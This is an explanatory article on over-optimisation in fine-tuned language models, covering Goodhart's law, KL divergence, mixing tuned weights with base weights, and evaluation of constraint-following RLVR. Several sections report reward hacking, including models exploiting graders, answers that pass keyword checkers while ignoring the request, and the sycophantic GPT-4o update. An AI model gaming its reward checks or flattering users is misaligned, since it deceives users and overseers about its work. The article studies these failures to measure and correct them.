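# Over-optimised fine-tuned models and whether mixing them with their base model repairs them

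## What it means to over-optimise a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning means training a machine-learning model further after its first, general round of training. Over-optimisation happens when this further training keeps raising a measurable score while the quality the score is meant to measure gets worse. Fine-tuning can also make a language model lose abilities it was not meant to change, or do well only on the examples it trained on. Engineers can try to repair a fine-tuned model without more training by averaging its internal numbers with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. How well this works probably depends on which fault the model has, so it is useful to distinguish them.

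### From raw text to a finished model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert explains that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this to produce a whole answer. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

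In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has three kinds of stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The model learns to follow instructions as a result.

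Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

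Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same write-and-score loop, but a program does the scoring. The program might compare a final number with the known solution, or check that a reply follows a formatting instruction.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives rough sizes for the three stages of an open recipe called Tülu 3, which uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Other recipes use a different order. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a first round of SFT, a long RLVR run, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined checked answers with learned preferences. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists and then transfer their skills to a single model. The three-stage order is still in use. *OLMo-Detect*, an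 October 2026 benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, adapts the Tülu 3 recipe for its own models.

Each stage starts from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and produces another. The starting checkpoint is the stage's reference model, and the resulting one is the tuned model. "Mixing with the base model" is therefore ambiguous, because a model trained in several stages has several earlier checkpoints it could be mixed with. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints, so the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints could each serve as the reference for a later one. Moving the final model's weights halfway back to the DPO checkpoint removes half of the change RLVR made, while moving them halfway back to the raw base removes half of the change made by all the stages, including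 the training that made the model answer questions at all.

The scores of their largest model, with 405 billion weights, suggest how unevenly a single stage can affect a model's abilities. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, rose from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and the chat score slightly, to 51.4%. The model was not broken, and a 3.5-point drop in one run is weak evidence, but someone who looked only at the chat test after the DPO stage would have missed the drop in MATH.

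### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so training optimises a measurable substitute, called a proxy. A reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, and a benchmark score is a proxy for general ability.

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the trouble with proxies. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

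This can come about in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, following an earlier classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate, but imperfectly. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, and misses some better ones.
- Extremal: hard optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds.
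- Causal: the proxy goes along with quality without producing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as their example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may come to score length itself, and training against it then yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: the system under training actively manipulates the measure.

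A proxy can also fail mildly or badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. If the gap has long tails, meaning that the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, harm becomes more likely. This makes intuitive sense, since strong optimisation selects for those errors.

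Lambert considers verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. But they are still proxies, and models in large reinforcement-learning runs have exploited graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

### Three different faults

Suppose a team trains a model to summarise news articles, using a reward model that happens to give longer summaries higher scores. The average reward rises from 6 to 9 on the training articles, and rises just as much on articles not used in training. But readers prefer the summaries the model wrote before this training, so the model is over-optimised. Collecting more articles would not help, because the reward model would still score long summaries too highly.

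A model trained repeatedly on the same 500 arithmetic problems might end up solving 98% of them, while its success rate on new problems of the same type drops from 70% to 61%. The measure is sound here, since correct answers are the goal, but the model has memorised its examples, which is overfitting. Training on more problems or making fewer passes would probably fix it.

Forgetting can happen even when the measure is accurate and the model generalises well. For example, a model trained on English contracts might get better at handling new contracts, and lawyers might agree that it has improved, while its score on French translation, which the training didn't cover, falls from 80 points to 55.

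The line between the first two comes from Lambert's textbook: an overfitted model fails to carry its gains over to new examples, while an over-optimised one really has improved at the proxy, and the proxy was never quite right. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of the course, adds that the reward score goes up on validation data too and calls this a measurement problem. The practical upshot is a little uncomfortable. Holding back some examples is the standard defence against overfitting, and it does nothing against over-optimisation if the same faulty score grades the held-back examples. (Usage in the field is looser than this. Elsewhere in the book Lambert applies "over-optimization" to any drop in performance outside the training distribution that comes from learning too much from a reward, which would take in a good deal of forgetting.)

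OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is a real example of the first fault. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the other signals during reinforcement learning. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users in trials preferred it, but some expert testers said it "felt off". The released model validated almost anything, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

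Forgetting is easier to measure. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) treats it as a loss of skill at predicting ordinary web text, and compares 14 language models with their base models. Yang also tried to reverse the loss without changing the weights, by giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty in the model's final predictions. This recovered less than 10% of the loss at best. Adding a temperature, a single number that makes all predictions more or less confident, raised the best result to 36%. But the same correction recovered 29% in a simulation where Yang had damaged a model at random, so even the 36% is weak evidence that the correction had found anything specific. It recovered almost none of the loss in models with extra pretraining on mathematics, which had lost the most. Most forgetting seems to involve more than a shift in word choice or confidence.

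One model can have all three faults. For example, a model might memorise a small set of maths problems during SFT, then learn to flatter users during RLHF because the reward model scores flattery too highly, and end up unable to use French. A tester can call such a model over-specialised if it has improved on the target benchmark (the test whose score training raised) and got worse on held-out tests (tests of abilities that training did not reward), even before knowing why.

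### How far the model has moved

Researchers who study these faults need a way to express how much a stage has changed the model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. In words: let the tuned model answer, see how much more probable each answer is under the tuned model than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale, and take the average. With P for the tuned model's probabilities and Q for the reference model's,

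KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × [log P(x) − log Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. If the two models agree everywhere, the result is zero. Suppose that at some point only two next words are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51. Because the direction matters, KL is not a true distance, although people in the field do talk about "KL distance".

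RLHF often penalises the KL divergence from the reference model. Training maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. The penalty is becoming less common. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it, although reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to keep the model fairly close to its starting point anyway.

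Lambert also reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task's data, predicts forgetting very well (an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect). However, KL divergence doesn't measure quality, since learning something useful also increases it. It compares only the models' outputs, so two models can differ in many weights and still answer almost alike.

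### One line through two sets of weights

The repair acts on the weights themselves. Subtract the reference model's weights from the tuned model's, one by one, and the result is the weight difference, a complete record of what the stage changed. Then add back only a share of it:

new weights = reference weights + λ × (tuned weights − reference weights)

The mixing coefficient λ (lambda) is the share of the difference between the tuned and reference weights that is added to the reference weights. If a weight is 0.20 in the reference model and 0.30 in the tuned model, λ = 0.5 gives 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25, halfway between the two. With λ = 1.2 the new weight is 0.32, which is past the tuned model in the direction that training moved it. The plain version of the method applies the same λ to every weight. A λ of 0 returns the reference model and a λ of 1 returns the tuned one. Values in between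 are interpolation, and values above 1 are extrapolation. The arithmetic requires no data, and the new model takes no more compute to run than the tuned one.

Mixing a model's weights with those of its own fine-tuned version often keeps accuracy high at every ratio. This is a special case, because averaging two networks that started from different random weights typically gives a network that performs no better than chance.

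Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, made the case with image classifiers and named the method WiSE-FT, from "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". Their main reference model was CLIP, which trained on web images with captions and can sort pictures into categories without further training. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested it both there and on five shifted sets, with the same kinds of object in sketches, sculptures, odd settings and so on. Accuracy, in per cent:

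| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (λ = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Half-and-half mix (λ = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned (λ = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Fine-tuning had raised accuracy on ImageNet by nearly ten points and lowered it on the shifted sets by about five. Mixing the fine-tuned model with the reference model gave higher accuracy than either on both measures. On the hardest photographs, which Wortsman and colleagues included because an older network had got every one of them wrong, accuracy was 77.7% for the reference model, 65.4% after fine-tuning and 79.9% for the mix. They also found that the damage was easy to overlook, because models fine-tuned with two different learning rates (the size of the training steps) could differ by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift.

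Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) extended this work to language models in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, where they called the weight difference a "task vector". They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting difference from the original model, which amounts to a negative λ. Toxic output fell from the original model's 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted encyclopedia text nearly as well as before. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that translation and reading comprehension declined as RLHF raised the reward. They interpolated between the weights from before and after RLHF to recover some of the lost performance. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) reported no sharp loss barriers, meaning sudden rises in error, on the straight path between base and post-trained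 language models.

The image results do not automatically carry over to language models. In WiSE-FT, the model always had to name the object in an image, whether a photograph or a sketch, and the reference model could already do this fairly well. By contrast, a language model's target benchmark and its held-out tests may have little in common. More importantly, the ImageNet labels were correct, so fine-tuning did not optimise CLIP for a faulty measure. CLIP did lose some of its breadth, which is close to forgetting, but mixing could restore that breadth because the reference model still had it.

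*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses mixing to test whether specialisation is reversible in a model fine-tuned to recognise bird species. On one measure, mixing the model halfway back towards its base raised its score on a held-out set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, while its score on the target set stayed about the same (91.5 against 91.1). This result comes from a single training run on one model, and the problem is again lost breadth.

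Over-optimisation is the harder case because the model learned its habit of giving long or flattering answers in the same training that taught it to follow instructions, and both are part of the same weight difference. If the habit and the skill weaken together as λ falls, mixing only has the effect of training less. If the habit fades faster, some value of λ keeps most of the skill and little of the habit.

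## Measuring whether a model has become over-specialised

Anyone repairing a tuned model first needs to know what training improved and what it damaged. Five checks cover most of this, and each compares the tuned model with its own reference model under the same test conditions.

1. Score both models on the target benchmark.
2. Score both on a sister test, which measures the same skill with kinds of item that training did not include.
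3. Score both on held-out tests of other abilities.
4. Ask people, or a separate language model, to judge the overall quality of the answers.
5. Read a sample of the answers.

If a model's score rises on the target benchmark but not on the sister test, this suggests overfitting. If both scores rise while the answers to the same prompts get worse, the model is over-optimised. If scores fall only on held-out tests, this looks more like forgetting.

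Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, published enough results on one model to go through all five. They wanted models to obey precise constraints on their output, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Their reference model was Tülu-3-8B-DPO, the DPO checkpoint of the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion weights. They took requests from the Tülu 3 SFT data, attached constraints that a short program can check, and trained the model with RLVR. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward depended only on whether an answer satisfied the constraints. The scores before and after, in per cent:

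| Test | What it measures | Reference | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints of types used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 |
| IFBench | New types of constraint | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Quality of ordinary chat answers | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 | +0.2 |

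It is easy to compare a tuned model with the wrong reference model. In their introduction, Pyatkin and colleagues compare their tuned model with the finished Tülu 3 8B, which scored 82.4 on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B had already gone through some RLVR, so the comparison understates the gain. They also trained a raw base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which afterwards scored 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3% on GSM8K. That model had never learned to chat, so its low scores are not evidence that the training damaged it.

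Copying the reference score from another paper is risky too. In *Tülu 3*, the DPO checkpoint has a BBH score of 65.8, against 68.7 in the table above. This difference is larger than the drop on MMLU, and it presumably comes from the test set-up.

### The target benchmark and its sister test

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test made up of 541 prompts. Each prompt combines a request with one or more instructions, of 25 types, that a program can check. For example, the reply might have to contain at least 25 sentences, avoid commas, or be written entirely in JSON, a data format.

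Instruction-following scores depend on how success is counted. Prompt-level scoring gives credit only if the answer follows every instruction in the prompt, while instruction-level scoring counts each instruction separately. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that would pass without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't make a good answer fail. Zhou and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 answers at between 76.9% and 85.4%, depending on the method. Switching methods partway through a before-and-after comparison could therefore show a gain of eight points even if the model had not improved.

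Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, along with 29 new ones. A high IFEval score might then reflect practice with those types, so they built a companion test, IFBench. It has 300 prompts, which add 58 other constraint types to real user requests kept out of training. One type asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. As in IFEval, a program checks the responses.

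The tuned model's IFBench score rose by 19.1 points, which rules out pure overfitting. If the model had only memorised how to satisfy its training constraints, it would have had no advantage on new types. A few IFBench constraints do closely resemble training ones. For instance, both sets include placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. But the gains are too broad for this overlap to explain. The success rate on IFBench's formatting constraints, few of which resemble the training ones, rose from 35.2% to 64.3%.

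Some of the IFEval gain may still be specific to IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues trained on their 29 new types plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's, varying the number between runs. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the number had less effect on the IFBench score.

The change in a model's score on the sister test matters here, not the gap between its scores on the two tests. *Tülu 3* used an earlier sister test, IFEval-OOD, on which the finished 8B model scored 24.3, against 82.4 on IFEval. From gaps like this one, *Tülu 3* concluded that "Models generally overfit to IFEval". That may be right, but a test with harder constraints would produce the same gap, and Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench.

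*Tülu 3* also reports a sister test that hardly moved. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the 8B model, the score on the competition problems in MATH rose from 31.5 to 42.0, but the score on the sister test, DeepMind Mathematics, rose only from 32.3 to 33.0. The 70B model gained 8.6 points on MATH and lost 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. *Tülu 3* attributes this apparent overfitting partly to format. The models had learned to write their working and answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which MATH often requires and DeepMind Mathematics does not. This habit interfered with the models' reasoning and with the program that extracts their answers. The models may therefore have improved at mathematics by more than the sister test shows, which could be checked by reading some of their answers.

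### Other abilities and ordinary chat

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects reasoning problems that models solve better when they work step by step. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems. The constraint training did not reward any of these abilities, so all three can serve as held-out tests. Scores on them changed only slightly.

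The drop on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The tested model and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 typical user requests. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Judges of this kind favour long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9%, compared with 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how difficult the request is, and how the two answers differ in length. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This correction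 narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The scores in the table are length-controlled, so a change in length alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 33.5% to 21.3%.

AlpacaEval 2 is still a proxy, since a language model does the judging. Preference training had raised the win rate from 12.4% at the SFT checkpoint to 33.5%, and the constraint training undid more than half of that gain. AlpacaEval 2 alone cannot show whether the model learned bad habits from the new reward or forgot some of its preference training, which the new reward did nothing to preserve.

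### How much of this could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate the size of this effect. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

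A score of 90% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 541), or about 1.3 percentage points. A score of 45% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is nearly 6 points for the IFBench score.

Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. To get the standard error of the difference, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. Applied to the results of Pyatkin and colleagues, this gives:

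| Test | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +11.1 | 2.0 |
| IFBench | +19.1 | 3.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | −12.2 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | −2.3 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | −1.1 | 1.4 |

Chance in the choice of questions could easily explain the drop on GSM8K and the 0.2-point rise on BBH. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is more than five standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The MMLU drop is small but about four standard errors, so it is probably real as well. A 2.3-point drop would have been too small to detect on a test of IFBench's size.

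These figures are rough. The formula assumes right-or-wrong scores, and Miller points out that it tends to overstate the error when scores can be fractions, as the judge's probabilities are. The MMLU score is an average over subjects, which gives small subjects extra weight and makes the error a little larger than the formula gives.

Two models usually do worse on the same questions, so when the individual answers are available, Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each question and computing the standard error of the mean difference. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, the standard error of the change is about 29% smaller than if the scores were treated as independent.

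Related questions need the opposite correction, because several questions about one passage are not independent evidence. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Instruction-level scores on IFEval have the same problem, because one answer may have to satisfy several instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's version of the test therefore groups instructions by prompt when computing the standard error, according to its guide, *IFEval*.

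None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might have lost one point on MMLU, or four, and finding out requires training the model again.

### Constraints satisfied, questions unanswered

IFBench uses new constraints but the same kind of grader as the training reward, so it can't detect an answer that satisfies the constraint but ignores the request. To look for such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 each request without its constraint, along with a model's answer to the full prompt, and asked it to score the answer from 1 to 10. The tuned model satisfied more of the constraints than the reference model, but its answers got lower scores on both IFEval and IFBench prompts.

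They also printed an answer from an over-optimised model. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its price per pot to make the most profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The answer repeats these required words over and over in bold type and gives no price or profit. A program that checks only the word count, highlights and keywords would accept it.

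One objection to the judge comparison is that some constraints make any answer worse. A summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will look odd to a judge who doesn't know about the rule, so a model that obeys more constraints would get lower scores even if it answered every request as well as possible.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) reports constraint satisfaction and response quality separately for IFBench. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts whose answers pass the program's check. Response quality is a language-model judge's score from 1 to 10 for how well the answer deals with the request, leaving the constraints aside. Yoon, Seo and colleagues repeated the constraint training on five models: two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without written-out reasoning,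 and the same Tülu-3-8B-DPO checkpoint that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in all five models.

They then looked only at prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint both before and after training, so improved compliance can't explain a lower score. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on these prompts. It fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model satisfied the constraint only after training. Satisfying a difficult constraint probably accounts for part of the loss, but clearly not all of it.

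One of their examples shows how this happens. The prompt is to explain a piece of Python code without repeating any word more than five times. The reference model explained the code in a few sentences, passed the check and got 7 out of 10. After training, the model's whole answer was the word "config", which also passed.

Answers generally got shorter. For the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning, the average fell from 485 tokens to 152. The judge's instructions include depth as a criterion and don't control for length, so some of the measured loss could come from a bias towards longer answers. But Yoon and colleagues also used three other instruction-following tests, which grade answers against detailed criteria, and the tuned models beat their reference models on only 14 of the 45 measures in those tests.

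The problem also appears in models that people use. In all three pairs of released OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after RLVR had higher constraint satisfaction and lower response quality than the DPO version before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its answer to one request. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, though the program counted the answer as a success. Among leading models, those with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. That is only a correlation between models that differ in many ways, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than the before-and-after comparisons.

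Pyatkin and colleagues had suggested adding a reward model's score to the program's. Yoon and colleagues' correction, which they call CALIF, needs no extra model. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x and constraints c, the probability of an answer y satisfies

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | y, x) × P(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second is how likely the answer would be if the request had no constraints. The word "config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, but the ordinary reward leaves out the second factor.

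Adding it directly fails in a new way. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus for likely answers, and the small Qwen3 model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable. Its average answer grew to 1,677 tokens and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead gives a bonus for staying within a range. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to each prompt with the constraints and one without them. The average log-probability per token of each answer, given the request alone, sets the lower and upper limits:

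- below the lower limit, the answer gets only the program's reward;
- between the limits, it gets a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it satisfies at least one constraint;
- above the upper limit, it gets nothing, because an answer that predictable is probably repetitive.

With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64% on average and quality stayed at 4.59, slightly above the reference models' 4.51, but more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction was lost. A stronger KL penalty, which pulls the model back evenly towards its original behaviour, did much worse. On the small Qwen3 model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality also removed almost all of the gain, leaving constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, against 22.22% before any training.

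### Losses that average accuracy hides

All the scores so far are averages over one answer per prompt. A model can get worse in at least two ways without its average falling.

One property to measure is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. Suppose that a reference model and a tuned model each answer 700 out of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, but the reference model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 72% and the tuned model 95%. Anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check will miss far more errors with the tuned model. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted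 by the number of answers in each band. Without the bands, overconfidence on hard questions could cancel out underconfidence on easy ones.

The other is variety. If a user or a program can check several attempts and keep the best, it matters whether at least one is right. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

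pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores 99.9%.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives the standard formula. If c of n attempts are correct,

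pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct attempt. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for instance, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The final score is the average over all problems.

RLVR often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k for large k, so measuring only pass@1 can miss the decline. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems and tested it on two other sets of hard problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

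A model's attempts can also become more alike in method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compares the approaches that models use to solve maths problems. Every model trained with RLVR covered fewer approaches than its base model, even when training had rewarded variety, apparently because those models varied the wording and kept the approach. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measures the share of all possible solutions that a model can reach. RLVR multiplied pass@1 by more than fifty but cut this share from 0.337 to 0.111, while a model trained with SFT instead kept more than twice as much of the share as the RLVR model did.

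A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@k falls. Chen and colleagues found that during training, a model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. They think RLVR itself causes the losses. It typically makes about eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably somewhere near 1/8, and its pass@256 is then already so close to 100% that more training on the problem cannot raise it. The extra training can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. A benchmark average combines the gains and losses, so testers have to compare the two models problem by problem to separate them.

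## Why training on several tasks can over-optimise one benchmark

The constraint-trained models in the previous section learned to pass the checker while their answers got worse. Training on several tasks at once often makes this less likely, because each extra task covers another ability. But all the rewards update the same weights, and some affect them much more strongly than others.

### How one reward comes to dominate

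A reinforcement-learning run with several tasks has a reward for each. A program might check the code and the arithmetic while a reward model scores the chat answers. Training needs a single number to raise, so developers add up the average rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient c that sets its importance:

J = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + cₙRₙ

To raise J, training computes a gradient for each reward. The gradient g₁ is a list with one number per model weight, and it gives the direction of change that raises R₁ fastest. It is long if small changes to the weights make a big difference to R₁. Each training step moves the weights a little way along the sum c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + cₙgₙ. If η is the size of the step and the step is small, the effect on any ability k is roughly

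change in Rₖ ≈ η × (c₁ g₁·gₖ + c₂ g₂·gₖ + … + cₙ gₙ·gₖ)

The dot product g₁·gₖ is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they oppose each other. Its magnitude grows with the length of each gradient.

If training rewards ability k, the sum contains the term cₖ gₖ·gₖ, which is never negative. That term is what holds the ability up when the other tasks pull against it. An ability that no reward covers has no such term, so its score goes wherever the other gradients happen to take it. (This may well be up. Training on maths often helps with science.)

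The coefficients give developers less control than they seem to. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 times a user-approval score. The model writes four answers to a hard question, all of them wrong, with approval scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every answer gets zero for correctness, so the rewards differ only because of approval, and on this prompt the model learns only to please the user. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be the same if the approval coefficient were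 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Without that division, the coefficient would change the size of the advantages, but correctness would still have no effect on them.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation in which a reward rises at a rate proportional to its standard deviation within groups of answers to the same prompt, and levels off as that standard deviation approaches zero. With the constant of proportionality fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

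Lambert offers a looser version of this idea as an intuition, saying that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. The equation suggests that an objective could be "easy" when the answers in a group differ on it. Tone and length vary in almost any group, so a reward can almost always select for them, but correctness on a hard problem varies only if the model sometimes solves it.

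### Unequal gradients between tasks

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how strongly different tasks push on the weights. They trained three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion) on two mixtures of tasks, using GRPO and program-checked rewards. The first mixture had four different kinds of task: programming-contest problems, MATH competition problems, questions about financial tables, and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The second had three maths datasets of different difficulty. Each training prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture, regardless of dataset size.

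On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient. In the maths mixture, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other sets' gradients, so the gradient itself was up to about 5.7 times as long. If an arithmetic gradient of that length is at right angles to a gradient from a harder maths set, their sum points only about 10 degrees away from the arithmetic gradient.

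Gradient length was a poor guide to how much the model had left to learn about a task. Programming had the longest gradients in its mixture but some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic gained least of all in the second half of training, when the model had almost nothing left to learn about it. When Wu and colleagues drew more prompts from the tasks with longer gradients, average accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and mixture, whereas it should have risen if gradient length were a good guide to potential gains. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the maths mixture, it fell from 69.7% to 66.0%: arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, while the hardest set lost seven points.

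They found that the size of the advantages, the accuracy on each task and the length of prompts and answers did not explain the differences between tasks. Noise may partly explain them, since a gradient estimated from a small batch includes random variation that makes it larger without helping the task.

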